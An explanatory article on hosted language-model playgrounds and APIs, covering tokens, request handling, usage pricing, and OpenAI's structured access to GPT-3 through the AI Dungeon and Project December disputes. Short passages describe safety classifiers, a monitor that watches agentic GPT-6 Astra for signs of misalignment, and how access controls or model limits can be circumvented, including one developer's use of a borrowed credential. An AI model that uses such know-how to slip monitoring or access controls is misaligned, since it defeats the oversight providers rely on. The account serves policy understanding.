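# Language-Model Playgrounds and APIs: Free Credits, Usage Pricing and Provider Control

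## What is a hosted language model, and what can a user do with a playground or an API?

A language model is a program that takes in text, predicts what is likely to come next, and writes it. A hosted language model runs on servers owned by its maker or a partner of its maker, and everybody else uses it over the internet. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models all work this way. Most people use them through a chat app such as ChatGPT. Playgrounds and APIs are mainly for people who want to build something. A playground is a web page where a person can try a model and its settings without writing code. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send text to the model and get a reply.

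### Weights, tokens and the context window

Language models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run inference on their own machines, train the model further, or keep it running for as long as they like. Some companies publish their models' weights, and these models are usually called open-weight models.

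With a hosted model, only the input and the output cross the network. The provider (the company that runs the model and sells access) chooses to keep the weights, so the user can't look inside the model, can't alter it except in ways the provider offers, and can't keep using it after the provider switches it off. Most people couldn't run the largest models even if they had the weights, because those models need racks of specialised chips.

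Models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that may be a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token, so a 3,000-word essay is roughly 4,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* instead gives about 3.5 characters per token for Claude, and the ratio varies by language. During inference, the model uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one and adds it to the end, then the calculation repeats for the following token.

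The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, or close to 800,000 English words. Up to 922,000 tokens can be input and up to 128,000 can be output. The current Claude models have windows of a million tokens and the same output limit, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. The window is a kind of working memory, separate from the text the model learned from in training, and it holds the model's only record of the conversation.

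### What a playground offers

The programmer Simon Willison wrote *How to use the GPT-3 language model* (2022) for people who had heard of OpenAI's GPT-3 but never used it. Willison had asked on Twitter whether people had tried the model, and the most common answer was that they didn't know how. Willison thought this was probably because OpenAI marketed GPT-3 as "the OpenAI API", which sounded like it would take work to use. Every API account included a playground, and new accounts came with $18 of trial credit. The playground had a text box, a Submit button and a panel of settings on the right, which Willison left alone for 99% of queries. The model wrote its continuation in the same box. A user could press Submit again for more text, or first add a line such as "Now add a twist" for the model to continue from.

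The playgrounds of late 2026 have more parts. Anthropic's *How do I use the playground?* describes a box for the user's message and another for a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation. The user can choose a model from a menu and set the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. The user then presses Run and gets the reply and its token counts. One tab shows the raw request sent to the API, and another turns it into code that a programmer can paste into a project.

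The quickstart for Google AI Studio, Google's playground, shows what a system prompt does. The user tells the model that it is an alien living on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, then asks about the weather and gets a long, grand answer. When the user changes the instruction to name the alien Tim, limit answers to three paragraphs and set a chipper tone, the same question gets a shorter, more cheerful answer. The model's weights are the same in both runs; only the instruction has changed. AI Studio also has a panel for safety settings and a "Get code" button. OpenAI's Playground has a system message, a temperature setting and a cap on reply length. According to FreeAcademy's beginner's guide, *How to Use the OpenAI Playground*, it can also export sessions as code.

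Temperature needs a little arithmetic. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the temperature *T* as a divisor:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. Low temperatures therefore give more predictable text, and high temperatures give more varied text. Temperature was once the first playground setting everybody learned, but providers decide which settings users can adjust, and it no longer works on several of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and LiteLLM, which makes software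 for connecting to many models, documents the same for Claude Fable 5.1. These models instead have an effort setting, which for GPT-6 Astra runs from "low" to "max" and controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Walker's (2026) university course page, *The OpenAI Playground*, uses older models precisely because they still expose the settings.

Playgrounds also save less of a user's work than they used to. Anthropic's playground replaced an earlier tool, Workbench, which kept prompts and their history and could run tests on them. The new one saves the current draft in the user's browser and not on Anthropic's servers, though requests still go through the ordinary API, which has its own retention rules. OpenAI's *Prompt management in Playground* describes saved prompts with version history, one-click rollback and side-by-side comparison, but in June 2026 the company announced the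 end of reusable prompts. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date and advises customers to move the prompts into their own code.

### The path of one request

Behind the playground sits the API. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has about the shortest request possible, and in the form in which it travels it looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 1024,
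  "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Hello, Claude"}]
}
```

The request specifies a model, limits the reply to 1,024 tokens and contains one message. The steps in processing it are easiest to follow in order, though a real system may do some of them at the same time.

The customer's software sends a key with every request. The key is a long secret string that the customer generates in the provider's web console, and the server uses it to identify the customer. Anthropic's *API overview* describes accounts with several workspaces, which let a company separate its projects and their spending. Each reply includes the ID of the organisation that the key belongs to. Anyone who has the key can run up the customer's bill, so both OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set an expiry date for their keys.

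Each account has a spending cap and a rate limit, which restricts requests and tokens per minute. A new OpenAI customer, on the tier called Build, may send GPT-6 Astra 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. A single request with the maximum input would use 92% of those tokens. The highest standard tier allows 40 million tokens a minute. A customer whose traffic rises too fast gets a 429 error, as does one who has reached a hard spending cap. If the model is overloaded, the customer gets a 503 error, and their software should wait and try again.

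The server then checks the request itself. Some checks are mechanical. For instance, Anthropic rejects a message request that is larger than 128 megabytes or uses a setting the model doesn't support. Other checks enforce policy. Claude Fable 5.1 is available only to accounts that let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. A request from any other account gets an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. The model also runs behind safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check text for prohibited content. If a classifier flags the text, the customer receives a refusal that names the category involved, and can have a different Claude model try the request.

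The model then runs inference, generating the reply token by token. Many applications show the reply as it is generated, and the provider can check it at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers can stop a reply partway through in Claude 4 and later models. OpenAI also runs a separate check on GPT-6 Astra when it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. This check looks for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review.

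The reply to "Hello, Claude" is "Hello!". With it come an ID, the name of the model and a stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible reasons: the model may have finished, reached the output limit or declined, or it may be asking the customer's software to run a tool, such as a database search, and report back. Last comes the usage record:

```json
{"input_tokens": 12, "output_tokens": 6}
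```

The provider bills by these numbers, and the charge here is less than two hundredths of a cent. The count of twelve tokens is high for two words and a comma, presumably because it includes the formatting that marks where a message begins and ends.

If the user now asks the model to describe language models, the customer's software has to send the whole first exchange again with the new question at the end, because the server hasn't kept it. In Anthropic's example, this second request uses 30 tokens of input and 309 of output. A third request would have to include all of that, nearly 340 tokens, plus the next question. Long conversations grow this way until they fill the context window, and the customer pays for the early messages again at every turn, though usually at a reduced rate. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps the conversation on the server, but a thread expires five minutes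 after its last request. Because the customer supplies the history, they can also write the model's earlier "replies" themselves, which Anthropic's documentation explicitly allows.

### Provider, customer and end user

Google's quickstart mentions a customer-service chatbot that will only talk about one company's products. If a shop builds one, Google is the provider and the shop is the customer, which holds the API account, pays the bill and writes the system prompt. The shopper who types a question about a late parcel is the end user. The shopper needs no account with Google, doesn't see the system prompt and may not know whose model is answering. Google sees requests that carry the shop's key and knows only as much about the shopper as the shop's software passes on. If Google blocks the key, the chatbot stops working for every shopper, including those who did nothing wrong. In a playground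 there is no end user, because the person typing holds the account.

### Where customers buy access

A customer can buy from the provider directly or from a cloud company that it already rents servers from, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. One might assume that in the second case the cloud company runs the model. Sometimes it does. Anthropic sells Claude by six routes of these two kinds, and its documentation sorts them as follows:

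| Route | Who operates it | Whose bill it appears on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google's |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google's |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's |

Amazon and Google thus each offer the same models twice, with a different operator each time. A business may prefer a cloud route because it has already committed money to that cloud or because its compliance rules require it. However, some features arrive later on cloud routes or are missing. Anthropic's faster, more expensive "fast mode", for example, is available only on its own API. The request format can also differ. AWS's *Request and Response* explains that on Bedrock, the request is sent inside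 one of Amazon's own API calls.

A user can also go through a gateway, a company that sells access to models from several providers through one account and one key. Switching to a gateway can be easy. Langdock, which resells Claude among other models, shows customers how to keep using Anthropic's own code library and change only the web address and the key. But a gateway can also alter a request before it reaches the provider. OpenRouter drops the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and passes the rest on, where Anthropic's own API would return an error. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one way of setting the effort level on recent Claude models, so a customer could have asked for more reasoning and not got it. Where the gateway holds the account with the provider, the gateway is the provider's customer, and the business that wrote the chatbot deals with the provider only indirectly.

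### How a chat subscription differs

A subscriber to ChatGPT or a similar app pays a monthly fee for a finished product. The provider writes the system prompt, chooses most of the settings and changes the model when it sees fit. An API customer pays for what it uses, writes its own system prompt and chooses the model. OpenAI offers the model behind ChatGPT in the API as "chat-latest", but it updates which model that name refers to and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use.

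ChatGPT and the API are also billed separately. According to OpenAI's *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*, a ChatGPT subscription does not pay for API use, and a subscriber who wants paid API access has to set up a second payment method. However, since October 2026 eligible Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 a month in API credits, and OpenAI lets subscribers who switch the option on spend their ChatGPT allowance inside some other companies' tools.

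## Why did OpenAI sell access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it?

OpenAI opened its API to models from the GPT-3 family on 11 June 2020, more than two years before it released ChatGPT. The API began as a private beta that developers had to apply to join. AI researchers usually published the models they wrote about so that others could check the results and build on them, and OpenAI had published GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, the year before. But it kept GPT-3's weights private and offered only hosted access.

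In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, sales would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, while an API would make the models available to smaller ones. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, but could not take back published weights if someone found a harmful use for them. It didn't think it could predict everything people would do with the models, so it preferred to start with a few customers and let in more over time.

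Citing revenue as a reason was a change for OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the company had started in 2015 as a lab "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and had added a for-profit arm only in 2019. The beta was free for its first two months. By September, tens of thousands of people had applied to use the API, and OpenAI had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

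GPT-3's size was a good reason to offer a hosted service, but not to withhold the weights. The model had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with about 3 gigabytes for the largest GPT-2. No single graphics chip of 2020 could hold them. But OpenAI could have published the weights while also selling access, and other companies could then have hosted GPT-3 for small customers too. Only revenue and the risk of misuse are reasons to keep the weights private. Both favored withholding the weights, so we can't tell from the announcement which mattered more.

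### The lesson of GPT-2

Before GPT-3, OpenAI had tried to limit misuse of GPT-2 while still publishing it. According to *Structured Access*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in several sizes and at first shared only the smaller ones, because it thought they would write less convincing fake news. It released the larger ones in stages during 2019.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages was a crude way to limit fake news, because the smaller models were worse at harmless tasks too. Each stage was also irreversible, since anyone could download the weights, retrain the model and pass it on. And the delay only worked if nobody else built the same thing in the meantime. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, follows an undergraduate's reproduction of GPT-2 and later replications by others.

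With GPT-3, OpenAI could offer the strongest model from the start and decide who used it and for what.

### Production review

Getting into the beta allowed a developer to experiment. Before an application could go live, it had to pass a production review, in which OpenAI asked five main questions:

- Is this a kind of use that OpenAI currently supports?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
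- How does the customer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

OpenAI said it would cut off uses that caused harm or were intended to cause it, such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It would also cut off applications that did too little to stop end users from misusing them, even if the customer meant no harm.

OpenAI gave a lot of weight to whether an application was open-ended, meaning that people could put in any prompt they liked and easily get large amounts of text back. Someone could produce a thousand fake product reviews with a general text generator, but not with a tool that picks out the keywords in a passage. An open-ended application also gives people OpenAI has never vetted access to nearly everything the model can do. Customers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the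 application, filtering content, capping the length of prompts and replies, or keeping the application to one topic.

Shevlane gives examples of how OpenAI applied this. OpenAI considered keyword extraction generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. It didn't want customers to build a chatbot that would talk about anything, but suggested in its documentation that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable.

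A customer could restrict a chatbot to one subject with the prompt alone. In Shevlane's example, the customer's software adds each end user's question to the end of a template. The template contains two mathematics questions with their answers, then a question about the 1996 US presidential election, answered with an apology and a statement that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. GPT-3 continues whatever pattern it receives, so it should respond to other off-topic questions the same way. Shevlane hopes this will work but doesn't test it. But OpenAI could see the prompts as they came in, so it could in principle notice if a customer loosened the template after the review.

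### The end of the waitlist

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. It still reviewed the applications they built. OpenAI (2021) said progress on its safeguards had made the change possible. It had added models that followed instructions better, a question-answering service meant to be more truthful and a free content filter for customers, and it monitored the API for misuse. The announcement included no figures on how well these measures worked.

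OpenAI prohibited customers from knowingly generating, or knowingly letting others generate, nine categories of content: hate, harassment, glorification of violence, encouragement of self-harm, sexual content (except for sex education and wellness), political content, spam, deception and malware. Political content included campaign material and other attempts to influence the political process. Much of this is legal for a person to write. OpenAI said it prohibited adult content, for example, because its system couldn't yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it intended to allow some acceptable uses as its filters improved. Customers therefore lost some acceptable uses because the filters were poor, as one of OpenAI's best-known customers had already discovered that spring.

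### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton built the first version at a hackathon in 2019. According to *2019*, an essay on the game's history, the early stories were still largely incoherent, but that November OpenAI released a much better version of GPT-2. Utah Business reported that the new version of the game had 100,000 players in its first week and over a million after six weeks. Because the GPT-2 weights were public, OpenAI had no say in what those players wrote. Walton's company, Latitude, then moved the game to GPT-3 and became an OpenAI customer.

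In early 2021, some AI Dungeon players were found to be using the game to generate sexual stories about children. Accounts differ on who raised the problem. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's own account, says that Latitude learned of the stories and approached OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on reporting in Wired, says that a new monitoring system revealed the stories and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

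OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit these stories. Latitude says it then had to either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude agreed with the prohibition but objected to the deadline and to how much OpenAI's filter blocked. It rushed out its own filter because it believed OpenAI might shut the game off.

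On 26 April 2021, Latitude began testing the filter without telling players. It worked badly, flagging even a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. TechSpot (2021) found that the filter had flagged one player's story for a line about a "green-jacket-wearing British boy". Another player told Vice (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*) that they were playing a mother and the game would not let the AI mention her children.

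Players were angrier about privacy. Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might go through the player's other stories. Latitude later wrote that it had to review stories by hand to stay within OpenAI's rules. One player, who used the game to deal with their experience of child sexual assault, compared the change to learning there had been a hidden camera in the bedroom. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

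The filter also led to bans, some for text the player hadn't written. Latitude had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on its own examples, and players found unsafe material in those examples. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the problem continued. It concluded that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data.

In August 2021, OpenAI and Latitude agreed on a compromise. When a player's input set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to its own models instead of blocking it, so the player could continue with slower responses. Latitude stopped reading players' unpublished stories the same month, and later changed its main provider. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) is marketing by the company that won the business, but it quotes Latitude's head of product and gives two plausible reasons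 for the switch: OpenAI's rules on violence didn't suit a game full of sword fights, and GPT-3 cost too much to run at the game's scale. AI Dungeon's *Equinox-31B* describes an open-weight model that Latitude has since trained on top of Google's Gemma 4.

Some players had left well before that. Within days of the filter test, more than 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a new competitor that used an open-source model called GPT-Neo. OpenAI could enforce its policy on its own service, but not on a game that ran on another developer's model.

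### Project December

Latitude gave in to OpenAI's demands, at least for a while, but Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, did not. In 2020 Rohrer built Project December, a website where people could talk to chatbots or make their own by writing a short description of a character and one sample of how it talked. The best-known built-in character was Samantha, a friendly companion. Rohrer had bypassed OpenAI's vetting of applicants by using a credential borrowed from a GPT-3 beta tester.

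The site became famous through Joshua Barbeau, who used it in September 2020 to make a chatbot that imitated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died in 2012. *The Simulation of Jessica* (Fagone, 2021) told the story in the San Francisco Chronicle in July 2021. Barbeau felt that the chats had eased his guilt at surviving her. Pereira's sister Amanda doubted whether this was a healthy way to grieve, and asked, "What happens if the A.I. isn't accessible any more?"

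Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of the article OpenAI raised its own concerns. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), which relies on an interview Rohrer gave The Register, reports that OpenAI worried about people training chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or close it, and one condition was an automated monitoring tool.

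In an interview with CodeNewbie that August, Rohrer said OpenAI wanted him to record all the conversations and flag some of them, which he called a gross violation of users' privacy. OpenAI had also told him it worried that people might act on a chatbot's advice about, for example, whether to kill themselves or whom to vote for. Rohrer thought adults should decide for themselves what to type into their own computers. He admitted that Project December had only been possible because OpenAI hadn't noticed it.

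Rohrer refused the terms, and on 1 September 2021 he posted OpenAI's email ending his access. According to Gadgets 360 (2021), he claimed ten days later that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. OpenAI didn't answer The Register's request for comment, so nearly everything known about the dispute comes from Rohrer. An opinion piece in TNW (2021) defended OpenAI's choice not to support Project December, which it dismissed as snake oil.

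Project December could also run on the open-source models GPT-2 and GPT-J, so losing GPT-3 didn't force it to close. Futurism reports that Samantha ran for a time on weaker models before Rohrer shut it down himself.

Both sides are easy to sympathise with. A chatbot that talks to grieving people about suicide is the kind of open-ended application that production review was supposed to catch. But according to Rohrer, one of OpenAI's conditions was to record and flag conversations that users thought were private. AI Dungeon's players had objected to a similar loss of privacy a few months earlier.

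### Shevlane's theory of structured access

OpenAI could make these demands because neither customer had the weights. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving its weights. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while letting people use the safe ones. Shevlane compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order. Most orders are for useful research, but somebody could order the parts of a bioweapon, so the laboratory has to screen orders.

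For this to work, the provider must prevent two things. One is prohibited use, whether or not the user intends harm. The provider can build limits into the model itself or into the rules for access. For example, to prevent people from using its language model for medical diagnosis, it could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want to make diagnoses.

The provider must also prevent users from modifying or reverse engineering the model, because otherwise they can remove the limits. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to do what its maker avoided teaching it. Someone with the training code and data can build a new version with no limits and share it with people the provider would have turned away.

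Shevlane argues that developers can't publish only the safe parts of a model, because a model is both information and a tool. People with too little of the information can't use the tool at all, and people with enough can use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. People could either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and have the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane puts GPT-2's staged release in the same class because it controlled which files people had but not what they did with them.

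A hosted service lets people use a model without having the file. The provider can see what users are doing, block those who break the rules, give some groups more access than others and limit how many requests each user makes. If it discovers a serious harm, it can still restrict what the model may do, or withdraw it. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them.

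Similar controls are possible for a model on the user's own computer, but they are weaker. Shevlane describes one method that makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it, and another that makes the model work well only with a secret key. The provider still can't see what the user is doing, and a determined attacker who has the file has plenty of time to get around the controls. Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle" and recommends it mainly where a hosted service isn't practical, as in a self-driving car that can't rely on an internet connection.

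Hosting has weaknesses as well. A user can collect a model's replies and train a new model on them, though Shevlane suggests limiting this with quotas. Outside researchers can't examine the model's weights, so Shevlane proposes letting them send their analysis software to the provider, which would run it on the model and return the results. The provider's control also matters less once somebody publishes a comparable model.

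### Does it give the provider too much power?

Shevlane himself raises the objection that structured access gives power to the companies that build AI. They decide who may use which capabilities, they have a commercial interest in those decisions, and they may not have to justify them to anyone.

Shevlane first replies that the company doesn't have to be the one to decide. Governments could set the rules and require providers to enforce them, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. An independent body could set standards, or run a shared platform that hosts models from many developers. This is a good answer to the objection in principle, but Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI itself decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Latitude or Rohrer could turn to a neutral third party.

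Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. People who download it can use it as they like, but they gain no power over how others use it. If "democratising" AI means that users decide together how it should be used, publishing the weights makes this harder, because people with their own copies can ignore any shared decision. This seems right, but it answers only part of the complaint. Rohrer wanted freedom from OpenAI's rules rather than a vote on them, and published weights do provide that freedom.

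Shevlane ends the reply by arguing that making a technology available to everyone can help the powerful more than the public. If handcuffs become widely available, the police gain more from them than the public does, because the police have the authority to arrest people. Likewise, an employer can use AI to monitor the staff, but the staff can't use it to monitor the employer. A provider that controls access could refuse to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression. Shevlane calls the handcuffs a crude analogy, and it fits surveillance software much better than a text generator, which is useful even to people with no authority over anyone. The protection that structured access offers also depends on whom the provider is willing to refuse, and a company that makes its money by selling access has a reason not to refuse its largest customers.

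## How is usage metered, and why do larger models cost more?

To turn the usage record into a bill, OpenAI applies a rate to each category of token and adds up the results. With rates in dollars per million tokens, one request costs:

cost = (fresh input × fresh rate + cache writes × write rate + cache reads × read rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000 + tool fees

Fresh input is text the model has to process from scratch. With prompt caching, the server stores its processing of some input (a cache write) and reuses it when the same text comes back (a cache read). The repeated text has to come at the start of the request, because the model's processing of each token depends on everything before it.

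Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about a 30,000-word staff handbook. The handbook is about 40,000 tokens and sits in the cache. An employee pastes in a long contract, which adds 10,000 fresh tokens, and the model writes 5,000 tokens of output. At the rates OpenAI published in late September 2026, the request costs a hundred times as much on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model at the time, as on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest:

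| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.0010 |
| Cache reads | 40,000 | $0.04 | $0.0004 |
| Output | 5,000 | $0.25 | $0.0025 |
| Total | 55,000 | $0.39 | $0.0039 |

Without caching, the Astra request would cost $0.75, because all 50,000 input tokens would be fresh. With caching, the first request costs $0.85, because storing the handbook at Astra's write rate of $12.50 per million tokens costs $0.50, instead of the $0.40 for reading it fresh. The second request brings the total to $1.24, against $1.50 without caching. Over ten requests, the company pays $4.36 instead of $7.50, if they all arrive before the stored copy expires.

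Caching saves money once the number of reads exceeds (*w* − 1) / (1 − *r*), where a write costs *w* times the fresh rate and a read costs *r* times. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the fresh rate to store text for five minutes and twice the rate to store it for an hour. A read costs a tenth of the fresh rate on most of its models, so the five-minute option saves money after one read and the one-hour option after two. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the fresh rate for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours, and the 12-hour option also saves money after two reads.

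Caching matters most in long conversations, because the customer's software sends the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the twentieth request contains 20,000 tokens, and the twenty requests together contain 210,000. Without caching, that input would cost $1.68 on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If every turn writes its new tokens to the cache and reads the old ones back, the input would cost about $0.28.

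### Reasoning and tools

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill these tokens as output even when they hide them from the customer. Google Cloud charges a single output rate for "response and reasoning" and reports the number of reasoning tokens in the data that comes with the reply. In the handbook example, the employee might see a 200-token answer that followed 4,800 tokens of reasoning. The visible answer would account for one cent of the $0.25. A higher effort setting can therefore raise the bill a lot even if the rates stay the same.

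Tools add further charges. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. Google charges $14 per 1,000 beyond a monthly allowance, but doesn't bill the retrieved text as input. Anthropic does, both in the turn that ran the search and in every later turn of the conversation. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form is 125,000, so fetching one such paper with Claude Fable 5.2 costs a dollar in input.

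Tool descriptions also count as input. Anthropic's tools for operating a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to a request before the model has opened a page. Some tools run on a server that the customer rents by time. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes of its smallest code-running container, and Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that one of its managed agents runs. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, the hourly fee is $0.08 of the $0.705 total, and tokens are most of the cost.

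Failed requests are usually free. Google charges only for successful requests, with one exception. Since 13 November 2026, if a Gemini 4 reply grows beyond 32,000 tokens and the connection then times out, the customer pays for the tokens that can still be retrieved.

### Prices in late 2026

The table gives standard rates in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its earlier versions, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's general price list and Google Cloud.

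| Model | Fresh input | Cache read | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 21 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 21 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 21 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | Late September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | Autumn 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Autumn 2026 |
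| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 4 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 4 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | From 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | 30 November 2026 |

Output costs exactly five times as much as fresh input in every row, but the cache rates vary more. The handbook request costs $0.296 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.288 on Claude Fable 5.2, and the whole difference comes from cache reads.

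These are list prices. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case, so what the biggest ones pay isn't public. Customers who buy Claude through AWS or Microsoft can find the bill harder to read, because Anthropic converts the dollar charge into "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each, and the cloud company's bill shows one line for the total.

Prices per token also aren't quite comparable between models, because models divide text into tokens differently. Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. A customer who moves from an older Claude model to a newer one with the same rates would therefore pay about 30% more to have it read the same document.

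### Discounts for waiting and surcharges for speed

Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the replies later. Flex processing, for single requests that aren't urgent, is also half price, but OpenAI is winding it down and has not added it to the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI now discounts background requests according to their deadline, by 30% if the work may take up to two hours and by 40% if it may take up to eight.

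Providers charge more for faster responses. OpenAI's fast mode costs twice the standard rates. OpenAI promised up to 2.5 times the speed when it introduced the mode for an earlier model in July, and Anthropic charges double for the same speed-up on Fable 5.2. Google's priority service costs 1.8 times the standard rate. With OpenAI's "ultrafast" option, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $24 for input and $120 for output. These introductory prices will double on 1 March 2027.

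Long prompts used to cost more per token at all three companies. In October 2025 Anthropic billed a whole request at a higher rate if its input exceeded 200,000 tokens. It has since dropped the surcharge, and on Claude 4.6 and later models a 900,000-token request has the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one. When a GPT-6 Astra request exceeded 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubled the rates for fresh input and the cache and raised the output rate by half, for the full request. A prompt of 272,000 fresh tokens cost $2.72, and one of 273,000 cost $5.46. OpenAI's November price list has no separate long-context rates. Google lists one rate for each Gemini 4 model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still costs twice as much for input above 200,000 tokens.

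Keeping processing in one region usually costs 10% more. OpenAI and Google charge this for regional service, and Anthropic charges it for processing only in the United States. AWS also charges 10% more for GPT-6 Astra in a single region, at $11 and $55.

Most of these adjustments multiply. A million input tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 at the standard rate. Processing them in fast mode in the United States raises the price to $4 × 2 × 1.1 = $8.80. Reading them from the cache in a US batch job instead lowers it to $4 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1.1 = $0.11, one-eightieth of the fast-mode price.

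### Why size and output cost money

A dense model, the simplest kind, uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a dense model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations per token. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, needs about 350 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. A model a tenth of the size needs a tenth as many operations and fits on fewer chips.

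By this count an input token and an output token need the same work, yet output costs five times as much because generating it uses the chips less efficiently. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. The model can process all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, with a single pass through the weights. But it generates output one token at a time, and each token needs another pass.

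Eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which were common when GPT-3 was new, can together fetch about 16 terabytes a second from memory and do about 2,500 trillion operations a second. At those peak speeds, fetching GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of weights takes about 22 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The model could read a 1,000-token prompt in about 0.14 seconds, but writing a 1,000-token reply would take about 22 seconds, and the chips would spend over 99% of that time waiting for memory.

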